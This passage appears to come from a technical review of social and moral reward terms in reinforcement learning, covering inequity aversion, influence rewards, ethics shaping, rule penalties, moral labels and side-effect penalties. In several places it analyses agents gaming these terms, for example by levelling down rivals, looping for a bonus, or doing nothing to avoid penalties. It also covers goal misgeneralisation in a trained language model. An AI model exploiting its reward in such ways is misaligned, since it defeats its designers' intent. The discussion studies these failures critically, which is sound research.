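If I destroy 6 of your 8 apples, we both have 2, and my score rises from −28 to 2. I have gained no apples, and you have lost three quarters of yours. Earning 6 more myself would raise my score to 8, but that may be much harder than destroying yours. In Cleanup and Harvest, I can instead fine you, which takes 1 from me and 50 from you, leaving me with 1 and you with −42. At a guilt weight of 0.05, being 43 ahead lowers my score by 2.15 to −1.15, which is still well above −28.

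Trained agents did level down in an experiment by Hughes and colleagues. Two agents were in separate rooms, with twice as many apples in the left room as in the right, and the agent on the right had a button that removed any apples the other had not yet collected. Pressing it earned nothing, and agents trained without a social term left it alone, but envious agents pressed it. Hughes and colleagues present this as a success because the formula was meant to capture how people in laboratory games give up some of their own payoff for fairness, but it is a failure for a designer who chose the formula to make agents considerate.

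The fines in Harvest are harder to judge. The other agents learned restraint from them, but Hughes and colleagues call the process "grossly inefficient" because huge amounts of reward were lost to punishment. An agent that is ahead in Harvest has often overpicked, so fining it does some good. But the envy term depends only on the gap in rewards, so it would equally encourage fining an agent that was simply better at finding apples.

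### A target split between self and others

*Social value orientation* is a psychological measure of how a person prefers to divide resources with others. Some people want to beat others by as much as possible, some want the best joint result, and some care mainly about what others get, as *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward term by expressing the split as an angle:

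$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{mean reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right), \qquad r_{\text{shaped}} = r_{\text{own}} - w\,|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta|$$

A target of 0° corresponds to the agent receiving all the reward, 45° to an equal split, and 90° to the others receiving all the reward.

The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. It is 45° whether everyone has 1 apple or everyone has 100, so the social term is the same in both cases. The formula also permits levelling down. If an agent has 2 apples and the others average 8, the angle is about 76°, and destroying enough of the others' apples to lower their average to 2 brings it to 45°. An agent with a target of 90° can fully satisfy the term by earning nothing, provided that the others earn something. These points follow from the formula, and the experiments did not set out to test them.

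McKee and colleagues showed how much a group's total reward can obscure when agents' rewards include a social term. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
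|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists had the highest total in HarvestPatch and by far the lowest equality. According to McKee and colleagues, most of them supported the group and took little, while a few specialised in collecting the apples. Collecting went against these agents' own target, but some agents had to do it. This was in effect a version of the lazy agent solution. A designer who looked only at the total would have picked this population as the best.

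McKee and colleagues credit diversity with the better results in the last row, because agents whose targets already differ have no need to sort themselves into givers and takers. Their experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of diversity, because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The mixed population in the table therefore differs from the altruists in its average target as well as its spread. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations averaged 764 in HarvestPatch against 666 for the uniform ones, but with a standard deviation of 236. Both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

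There is better evidence that the term produced the intended behavior. In one mixed population per game, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch, and they cleaned up more waste. They also tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to pick.

### A reward for influencing others

Sharing, inequity aversion and target splits all require agents to see one another's rewards, which they may not be able to do outside a simulation. Jaques and colleagues tried a term that needs only the others' actions. It pays an agent for changing what the others do. At each step, the training program compares how likely agent $j$ is to take each of its possible actions, given what agent $k$ has just done, with how likely it would be if $k$'s action were averaged out. The bonus for $k$ is the difference between the two, added up over the other agents:

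$$r_{\text{influence},k} = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If $j$ would normally turn left half the time, but turns left 90 percent of the time after $k$'s move, then $k$ earns $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If $k$'s move makes no difference to $j$, $k$ earns zero.

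In a simple test, one agent was trapped in a box that another could open. The second agent opened the box in 88 percent of episodes when trained with the influence reward, but without the reward it never opened the box and only ate apples. In Cleanup, an agent trained with the influence reward learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple. Other agents that could not see the apples began to read its movements as a signal.

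| Training | Collective reward in Cleanup | Collective reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social term | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence as estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward outperformed agents with no social term, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues noticed that collective reward was very high when one of the five agents failed to learn to pick apples, because only four agents were then competing for them. They excluded those runs.

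The formula doesn't distinguish help from harm. Opening the box changed what the trapped agent did, but a threat or an obstruction changes behaviour too. A hospital robot that lunges at a patient strongly influences where she steps next. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others uncooperatively, and that results may depend on the environment and the weight. They also mention an earlier game character, designed to maximise a related quantity, that tended to stay near the player. In their own games influence did lead to cooperation, so the concern about harmful influence remains theoretical.

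Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer than influence through actions. The listener learns only from its own task reward and can ignore any message, so a speaker gains influence only by being useful. Consistent with this, the agents most influenced by messages also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. As they note, the argument relies on repeated contact. Listeners can learn over time to ignore a speaker that lies, but not if they meet it only once.

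### A guilt weight taken from people

Each of these terms has a weight that the designer must choose, usually by trying several and keeping the best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure one in people instead. They used public data on 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes also for a partner, and who rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered a volunteer's happiness when the volunteer had made the choice than when the partner had, and used the difference, 1.118 points, as the guilt weight.

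They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery game. An agent that chose the lottery for both players paid a penalty of $w$ times its partner's shortfall, the amount by which the partner's payoff fell below the lottery's average. Mehta and Shah compared four weights:

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
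| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| *People choosing for two* | *0.484* | |

With the human-derived weight, the agents chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, close to the volunteers' 48.4 percent. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the size of a social term better than a designer's guess can.

The evidence for that is thin. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly −13 to 16, and Mehta and Shah acknowledge that it is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The units also differ. In the human data the number is in points of happiness per bad outcome, while in the game it multiplies a shortfall in payoff, and there is no obvious reason why the same figure should work for both. The share of safe choices rose with every increase in the weight, and 1.118 was the highest weight they tried, so an ordinary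 search might have found a closer match slightly above it. They trained each setting with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.398 and 0.459 is luck.

Even an exact match with the human rate would be weak evidence of why the agents chose as they did, because an agent that ignored the lottery and picked the safe option at random 48.4 percent of the time would match it too. Showing that the agents resemble people would require checking that they play safe in the same lotteries and become more careful when a partner is involved. The human rate is also not a standard of good conduct, since the volunteers may have been too reckless or too timid with their partners' money.

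The term itself encourages too much caution, because it penalizes the agent when the partner does badly in a lottery but doesn't reward it when the partner does well. Suppose the agent chooses between a safe option that gives each player 8 and a lottery that gives each player 20 or 0, independently and with equal probability. The lottery is better for both on average, but at a weight of 1.118 the expected penalty is $0.5 \times 1.118 \times 10 \approx 5.6$, which cuts its value to the agent from 10 to 4.4. The agent therefore chooses the safe option, and each player gets 2 less on average. The returns in the table fall as the weight rises, which is consistent with this effect, though some of the fall may be the penalty itself if the totals include it.

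### Why a selfish agent would accept such a term

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) make the more basic objection that all these terms add something to an agent's reward that the game does not provide. A designer who trains the whole group can impose them, but an agent with its own owner and interests may have no reason to adopt them. It might have a reason in the Stag Hunt, where a prosocial agent can lead its partner to the better equilibrium, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma a lone prosocial agent gets exploited.

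They propose that agents sign a contract to hand over part of their actual rewards. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others:

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

This has the same form as reward sharing with $\lambda = 1 - s$, but the agents actually transfer rewards, so one agent's transfer changes what another has to gain. Willis and colleagues apply this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting earns a player 1 extra and cooperating gives its partner 3. Under the contract, a defector keeps only $s$ of the extra 1, while a cooperator gets back $3(1-s)$ of the 3 it gave. These are equal at $s = 3/4$, so if both players hand over slightly more than a quarter of their rewards, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Both have good reason to sign, because each gets 3 from mutual cooperation, compared with 1 from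 mutual defection.

The share of reward that players must give away to resolve the dilemma can rise with the size of the group. In one three-player version, where each player's cooperation benefits both of the others, the players can keep only 3/5 of their rewards. In another, where each player's cooperation benefits just one other player, they can keep 3/4, as long as each gives reward only to the player whose cooperation it depends on. Sharing everything equally always resolves the dilemma, because every player then receives the same fraction of the total, but in some larger games the players have to share almost everything.

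Willis and colleagues derive these results from payoff tables, without training agents. The contract also needs a currency that all the agents value equally and a means of enforcement, such as a court or a program that executes the transfers automatically. Without enforcement, an agent can promise a quarter of its reward, benefit from the other's cooperation and then keep all of it. Where agents instead learn during training how much reward to transfer to one another, the transfers can be exploited.

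## Social terms built from rules, moral labels and human behaviour

A robot that works among people, such as patients in a hospital corridor, cannot observe their rewards, so it cannot use a social term built from other agents' rewards. Its designer has to take the standard of good conduct from another source, such as records of what people do, written rules or moral judgements of particular actions. Some designers avoid defining good conduct and instead penalise the agent for changing the world more than it needs to.

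### Doing what most people do

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. The designer of a shopping robot may struggle to record many people in one supermarket, but can more easily record people wandering around a shopping district. These people have different goals from the robot, but few of them push others over. Wu and Lin use such records to estimate how likely a person is to take each action in each state, and they reward or penalise the agent where its behaviour differs sharply from what people do. They call this *ethics shaping*.

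Write $\pi(a)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in the current state, $h(a)$ for the probability that a person does, and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's probabilities from the human ones. The added reward for taking action $a$ is

$$r_{\text{ethics}} = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } \pi(a) > h(a) \text{ and } h(a) < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } \pi(a) < h(a) \text{ and } h(a) > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

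The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the penalty applies only to actions that people almost never take and the bonus only to actions that they nearly always take. Most choices, such as which aisle to walk down, fall in between and receive neither. The constants $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the sizes of the penalty and the bonus separately.

In Wu and Lin's main test, a robot starts in one corner of a room of 10 by 10 squares and must fetch milk from the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 on every other move. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square soothes the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but the task reward ignores both. The number of babies hurt ranges from none to several across the 48,620 shortest routes. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to hurt fewer babies and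 soothe more, and learning took about as long as without it. The robot also soothed more babies than the simulated people did, which Wu and Lin attribute to the planning ahead involved in reinforcement learning.

Wu and Lin synthesised all the human data. In the milk task, the data came from random walks that avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones with probability 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover two rules that Wu and Lin put into the data, but not whether records of real people contain such rules clearly enough to learn from. The same limitation applies to their two driving tasks, in which the agent learned to hit far fewer injured cats and to pick up more confused elderly people stranded in traffic.

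The milk task may also have a loophole. The robot's state consists only of its position, so a square next to a crying baby is the same state, with the same human probabilities, before and after the robot soothes the baby. The bonus is therefore the same whether or not the baby is still crying, and the robot could earn it again by stepping away and coming back. This is an inference from the formula, and Wu and Lin report no such behaviour.

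Suppose a person on the neighbouring square steps towards the baby with probability 0.95 and splits the rest evenly among the other three moves. An untrained robot picks each move with probability 0.25, so $D \approx 1.70$. With $c_p = 2$, each visit to the square adds about 3.4 to the reward and the two moves of a round trip subtract 2, so the robot gains about 1.4 each time it goes back and forth. But the bonus shrinks as the robot acts more like people. Once it steps towards the baby 80 percent of the time, $D$ falls to 0.14 and a visit adds only 0.28. The loop stops producing a net gain when that probability reaches about 0.45, before the robot has fully learned the loop. A larger $c_p$ would keep the net gain positive for longer.

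This brake is unusual in a bonus, and it may be why the robots still reached the milk. But a robot that passes a soothed baby again and walks on can still be penalised for ignoring a baby who no longer needs help, because people in that state almost never walk on. To fix this, the designer would have to record which of the five babies are still crying, both in the robot's state and in the data on people's behaviour. This would multiply the number of states by 32.

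Ethics shaping assumes that rare acts are wrong, which also causes problems. Where hardly anyone stops for a stranger who has collapsed, ethics shaping would penalise a robot that does.

### Rules and a theorem prover

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the majority can write the rules down. Simple rules are easy to check, but real ones come with definitions and exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Applying this rule also requires defining turning right as proceeding and, for example, moving within a metre of another object as unsafe.

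Neufeld writes such rules in a logic that allows exceptions to override general prohibitions. At each step of training, a program translates the agent's situation into the same logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the rules forbid the action the agent has chosen. The agent gets a fixed penalty if they do and zero otherwise. It learns the penalties as a separate score from the task reward, and Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty then has no effect on which policies count as ethical.

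Neufeld tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but the rules require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under these rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. Neufeld also tried a supervisor that uses the same prover to block forbidden moves during play.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
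| Task reward only | 0.851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Penalties in training | 0.142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Supervisor during play | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
| Both | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448 |

The supervisor alone made Pac-Man play badly because it stepped in only at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects that a road is private only when it reaches the gate, and then has to turn back. Penalties in training let the agent plan a permitted route from the start but did not prevent every violation, so the penalties and the supervisor worked best together.

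Some moral distinctions disappear when rules are converted into penalties. Suppose a hospital robot must give way to patients, and must sound a warning if it fails to give way. In Neufeld's system, the robot gets the same penalty for passing with a warning as for passing silently, because the duty to give way forbids both. Neufeld suggests graded penalties for such cases but does not test them.

The agent's inputs can also be too coarse for the rules. As with the soothed baby, an agent can't learn a distinction that its inputs leave out, whatever the reward. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue one. The prover applied it correctly, but the agent's input only counted the ghosts nearby, without their colours, so it went on avoiding both. Once Neufeld gave it a separate input for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020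 orange ones.

In the same maze, Neufeld trained an agent to put avoiding violations strictly before scoring points. It stayed in its starting position, where it could not break any rule. This shows a general weakness of terms made only of penalties. Their highest possible value is zero, and an agent can often achieve it by doing nothing.

Bonuses for praiseworthy acts have the opposite weakness. They can reward an agent for letting problems arise or even causing them, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt so it can collect it again. A robot that gets a bonus for helping patients who have fallen has no reason to make the floor less slippery. If it instead gets a penalty for leaving a fallen patient on the floor, it can't gain from repeated falls, but it can avoid the penalty by staying away from corridors with patients in them. Neufeld's rules can require a good act by forbidding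 the alternatives, but they don't reward doing more than duty requires. Ethics shaping uses both a penalty and a bonus, so it has both weaknesses, though its bonus fades.

### Moral labels on text games

A third way to build the term is to have people judge actions one by one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* for 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading publisher of the 1980s. In these games, the player reads a description and types or picks what to do next. Students learned the games' programming language, read more than 400,000 lines of source code over six months, and marked every line where something morally significant could happen. They counted an act as morally significant if any of several moral traditions, from law to utilitarianism, treats it that way. They graded each act from 1 to 3, so that murder counts 3, theft 2 and attempted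 theft 1.

The labels showed that the games sometimes reward immoral actions and fail to reward good ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points were immoral. One game gives points for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives none for helping an old man.

They then trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a language model that labelled each proposed action, written as a sentence beginning with "I", as immoral or not. One version subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each action labelled immoral. The other, known as *policy shaping*, left the reward unchanged but subtracted 10 from such an action's estimated value when the agent chose what to do. They also ran both versions with the students' labels in place of the model's.

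| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of available points won |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical term | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, model's judgement | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, model's judgement | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that policy shaping with the model's judgement reduced immorality by 64 percent, but their averages give 39 percent. They conclude that policy shaping works better than reward shaping. The comparison isn't quite fair, because policy shaping's penalty of 10 amounts to a ban, while an agent can earn back reward shaping's penalty of 0.5. They also point out an advantage of reward penalties, which can take an action's consequences into account. Their language model read only the action itself, but whether "I take the lamp" describes theft depends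 on where it happens.

The agents also won less than 4 percent of the points, which makes a trade-off between ethics and points easy to avoid. Expert players, who won all the points, averaged 14.12 on the same immorality scale, because some of the games can't be finished without acting immorally.

MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, measures the trade-off more directly. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover deception, killing, stealing and other violations, as well as gaining power and reducing others' well-being. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on ten of the games. In the results below, a player that chooses at random scores 100 for both violations and power.

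| Agent | Share of available points won | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, half strength | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Steered after training, full strength | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |

Training on points alone made the agent much more harmful than random play. The artificial conscience, which again lowered the values of harmful actions without changing the reward, removed most of that excess harm and reduced the agent's points by two percentage points. The last two rows show Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, which mixes the trained agent's choices with those of a classifier that avoids one kind of violation at a time. They present it as the better method, and it has the advantage of needing no retraining. On these figures, though,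 it gave a slightly lower violation score but lost nearly half of the agent's points, and with the method at full strength the agent played no better than chance.

Mujtaba and colleagues also found that killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They think this is because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a serious one, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. An agent trained to avoid killing may therefore lie more. That is probably an improvement, but the benchmark's total counts every violation equally, so it would be the same whether an agent replaced killing with lying or lying with killing.

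The language models in both sets of experiments are now several generations old. LLaMA 2, which played in Mujtaba and colleagues' experiments, won about as many points as random choice would have, so its scores are weak evidence of what a capable model would do.

### Moral rewards for a language model

Later work trained language models themselves to act on moral rewards. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) gives a reason for such training. It introduces *MoralSim*, a test that puts models into repeated social dilemmas with an explicit moral context, and finds that they often fail to act morally when doing so lowers their payoff.

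Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, an open model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They replaced the game's payoffs with one of two moral rewards. The first, from duty-based ethics, is −3 when the model defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The second, from utilitarianism, is the sum of both players' payoffs. Under either reward, the model loses 6 for any reply that is not a legal move.

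In training against a partner that copies the model's previous move, the model with the duty reward almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators, and the model with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues also trained some models to be selfish first, and found that either moral reward could largely undo this. The moral training overrode the literal instruction in the prompt, which was to get the highest possible score.

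Two players who always defect never break the duty rule, because neither ever defects against a cooperator. The trained model did not exploit this loophole and even learned a general preference for cooperation, which the rule does not reward.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new names for the moves. The model trained with the duty reward almost always kept to its rule. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where defection would have produced a larger total. It had been rewarded for the total payoff, but cooperating always raises the total in the training game, so "cooperate" and "maximise the total" earned the same reward there. This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the delivery robot that kept going east.

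The models' behaviour also changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two move names used in training, which suggests that the models had partly learned to favour a word. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a related weakness in language models generally, which is that their verdicts on moral dilemmas tend to vary between repeated runs and with superficial changes in wording. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to show that the model learned a general moral framework.

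A designer can also train a model without a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the choices that a selfish or a moral player would make in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and trains the model to reproduce them. This leaves no reward to exploit, but the training data still come from one kind of game, so it is still unclear whether the behaviour generalises.

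### Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it doesn't require somebody to say which acts are good or bad, as all the terms above do. It is meant to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid, such as smashing a vase on the way to a delivery.

*Relative reachability* penalises the loss of options. Let $b$ be the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing, and $s$ the state it is actually in. For every possible state $x$, let $R(s, x)$ be 1 if the agent could still get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it could not. (A finer version gives values in between, which are lower for states that take longer to reach.) The penalty is

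$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(b,x) - R(s,x),\,0\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of possible states. If the vase is whole in half of those states, and all of them were reachable before, smashing it costs 1/2. Moving it to a shelf costs nothing, because the robot can put it back.

*Attainable utility preservation* measures options by how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer picks $n$ auxiliary rewards, which need have nothing to do with the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could expect under the $i$-th of them after taking action $a$, and the penalty is

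$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{wait})\,\big|$$

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for holding the vase and another for being inside the locked pharmacy. If the robot waits, its values for them are 4 and 0. If it smashes the vase, they are 0 and 0, so the penalty is $(4 + 0)/2 = 2$. If it takes the pharmacy key from a desk, they are 4 and 6, so the penalty is 3. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as much as losses, which discourages the robot from acquiring power it doesn't need. Relative reachability would not penalise taking the key if the robot could put it back.

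Neither formula distinguishes a good change from a bad one. Relative reachability penalises the robot for bringing a patient her drug, because once she swallows it, it can't be returned to the bottle. If the robot frightens her and its description of the world doesn't include fear, neither penalty counts the fright. Agents can also find ways round such penalties.

### Who decides, and what each term misses

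| Term | Who sets the standard | What the term misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shaping | The people in the records | Good acts that few people do |
| Rule-triggered penalty | Whoever writes the rules | Wrongs that no rule covers, and how bad each violation is |
| Moral labels | The annotators | With a model in their place, often the context of the act |
| Duty reward in a repeated game | The designer who picks the rule | Everything before the previous round |
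| Utilitarian reward in a repeated game | The designer who picks the theory | How the total is divided |
| Side-effect penalty | The designer who picks the baseline and what to measure | Whether a change is good or bad |

In every row, someone makes a value judgement before learning starts. Ethics shaping comes closest to a public standard, but the designer still chooses whose behaviour to record. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed set of moral labels represents some perspectives and not others, and they strongly discourage using theirs in deployed systems. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, set aside the question of who should choose the values and treat them as interchangeable components.

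### The case for virtues, and a reply

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue against starting from either rules or rewards. They say that rules must be written in advance, so they fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that an agent can obey them without forming lasting habits. A single reward combines several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them and invites gaming. They would rather train virtues, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty, and test whether these last when the experimenter changes the agent's partners or reverses its incentives.

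One method they recommend takes a *virtue prior*, a set of probabilities with which a virtuous agent would choose each action, and trains the agent to maximise

$$\text{expected return} - \lambda \times \text{mean squared distance from the prior}$$

with $\lambda$ setting how closely the agent has to follow it. This is a close relative of ethics shaping, with an ideal person in place of the average one. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that both the prior and $\lambda$ are hard to choose in complex settings. They also ask whether any such method can avoid reducing ethics to a single number in the end, and this formula does exactly that. Their paper is a programme for research and has no experiments of its own.

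A defender of explicit rules could cite Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed design, which first filters out actions that break rules the agent must never break, and uses virtue only to choose among the rest. The defender could add that someone has to write the virtue prior too, and that a table of probabilities is harder to dispute than a written rule. Tennant and colleagues (2023) similarly note that explicit rules make it easier for regulators to oversee a system and impose penalties, but they favour combining rules with learning, partly because nobody has defined harm precisely enough for a robot. Neufeld's experiments partly answer the objection that rules are rigid, since the rules there had exceptions and a new permission changed what the retrained agent did. However, the Pac-Man agent that refused to move supports the case against explicit rules.

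The defender's best evidence comes from the language model that learned to cooperate. It kept cooperating when the incentives changed, which is the kind of disposition Ghasemi and Crowley ask for, but this was a problem in the game where both players did better by defecting. A test of whether a disposition lasts therefore also needs someone to specify when it should change.

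## Combining the task reward with the social term

After choosing a social term, a designer must decide how to combine it with the task reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, describes two common approaches. Many researchers add a reward for good conduct alongside rewards for goals such as profit or efficiency. Others only penalise bad conduct, which turns ethics into a constraint on the task.

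A small example shows how much depends on the method. Suppose a robot has three policies to choose from, and each earns the same scores in every episode:

| Policy | Task score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Policy A does the task and ignores people, C looks after people and never does the task, and B does some of both. All three are on the Pareto front, since switching between any two raises one score and lowers the other. A designer who wants a robot that is both useful and considerate would probably pick B.

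### A fixed weight

With a weight $w$ on the social score, A is worth 10, B is worth $4 + 4w$ and C is worth $10w$. B beats A only if $w$ is above 1.5, and it beats C only if $w$ is below 2/3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the agent never picks B. It picks A when $w$ is below 1 and C when $w$ is above 1. At $w = 1$, A and C tie at 10 and B is worth 8.

On a graph with the task score on one axis and the social score on the other, B lies below the line from A to C, so it isn't on the *convex hull*, which is formed by the policies that some weight selects. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe such policies as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front. Ivanov and colleagues give the same warning about mixing an agent's own reward with the group's at a fixed rate.

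Whether this matters depends on whether the designer cares about long-run averages or individual episodes. A robot that plays A in 60 percent of episodes and C in the other 40 percent averages 6 on the task and 4 on the social score, which beats B. If only the averages matter, the designer doesn't need B and loses nothing by using a weight. But if each episode involves a different patient, a robot using this mixture shows no consideration to 60 percent of them.

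A fixed weight is simple to use, since it works with any ordinary learning algorithm. It also lets the designer train the two parts separately. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the value of a weighted reward equals the weighted sum of the separate values, because returns are sums. So they train a selfish estimate and a social estimate side by side and mix them only when the agent acts. They can then train the social estimate with methods that work out how much each agent contributed to a shared result.

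But the designer has to know the right exchange rate before training, and Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, point out that this is rarely possible in practice. The rate also depends on the size of the task reward, as it did in the hospital corridor. And a tiny adjustment can switch the robot from A to C. Raising the weight from 0.99 to 1.01 takes it from ignoring people to ignoring its job.

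For problems where each score is the welfare of a different group, Michailidis and colleagues avoid weights by learning a set of policies and discarding the unfair ones. They sort each policy's scores from lowest to highest and take running totals, so (8, 0) becomes (0, 8) and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). The second policy now *dominates* the first, meaning it is at least as good on every running total and better on at least one, although each policy's original scores add up to 8. The team tested the method on planning transport networks for Xi'an and Amsterdam. The method treats all scores as interchangeable, which is reasonable for the residents of two districts but not for parcels delivered and patients knocked over.

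### A weight computed to guarantee ethical behaviour

A designer can sometimes calculate the weight on the social term instead of guessing it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) presents a method for this called *ethical embedding*. It starts with a task reward $R_0$, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking norms and a bonus $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on both the penalty and the bonus. The goal is the ethical policy with the highest task score.

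They prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight $w_E$ for which every policy that maximises

$$R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is the kind they want. The idea of the proof is to raise the weight until each unethical policy loses. An environment with a finite number of states and actions has a finite number of policies that don't randomise. Each unethical one falls short of the ethical ones by some fixed amount on the ethical scores, so a large enough weight makes it worse than they are. The largest weight that any unethical policy requires is enough for all of them. Neufeld relies on the same result with a single penalty score.

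Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues work through a small grid game in which garbage blocks a robot's way. The robot earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 on every other move. It loses 10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and earns 10 for pushing it into a bin. Their algorithm finds three policies that are best at some weight, with these discounted values:

| Policy | Task | Penalty | Bonus | Best at weights |
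|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but doesn't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The boundaries are the weights at which neighbouring policies tie. The first two tie when $4.67 - 10w = 2.27$, so $w = 0.24$, and the last two tie when $2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w$, so $w = 0.7$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71, and a robot trained with it took the garbage to the bin on its way to the goal. At a weight of 0.5, the robot would have harmed nobody but left the bin empty, and a designer who had guessed that weight might have kept it.

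Finding the boundaries requires computing part of the convex hull, which takes much more work than solving the game for a single weight. The method therefore suits small environments that the designer can model exactly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave more complex environments to future work. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez have since extended the method to groups of agents.

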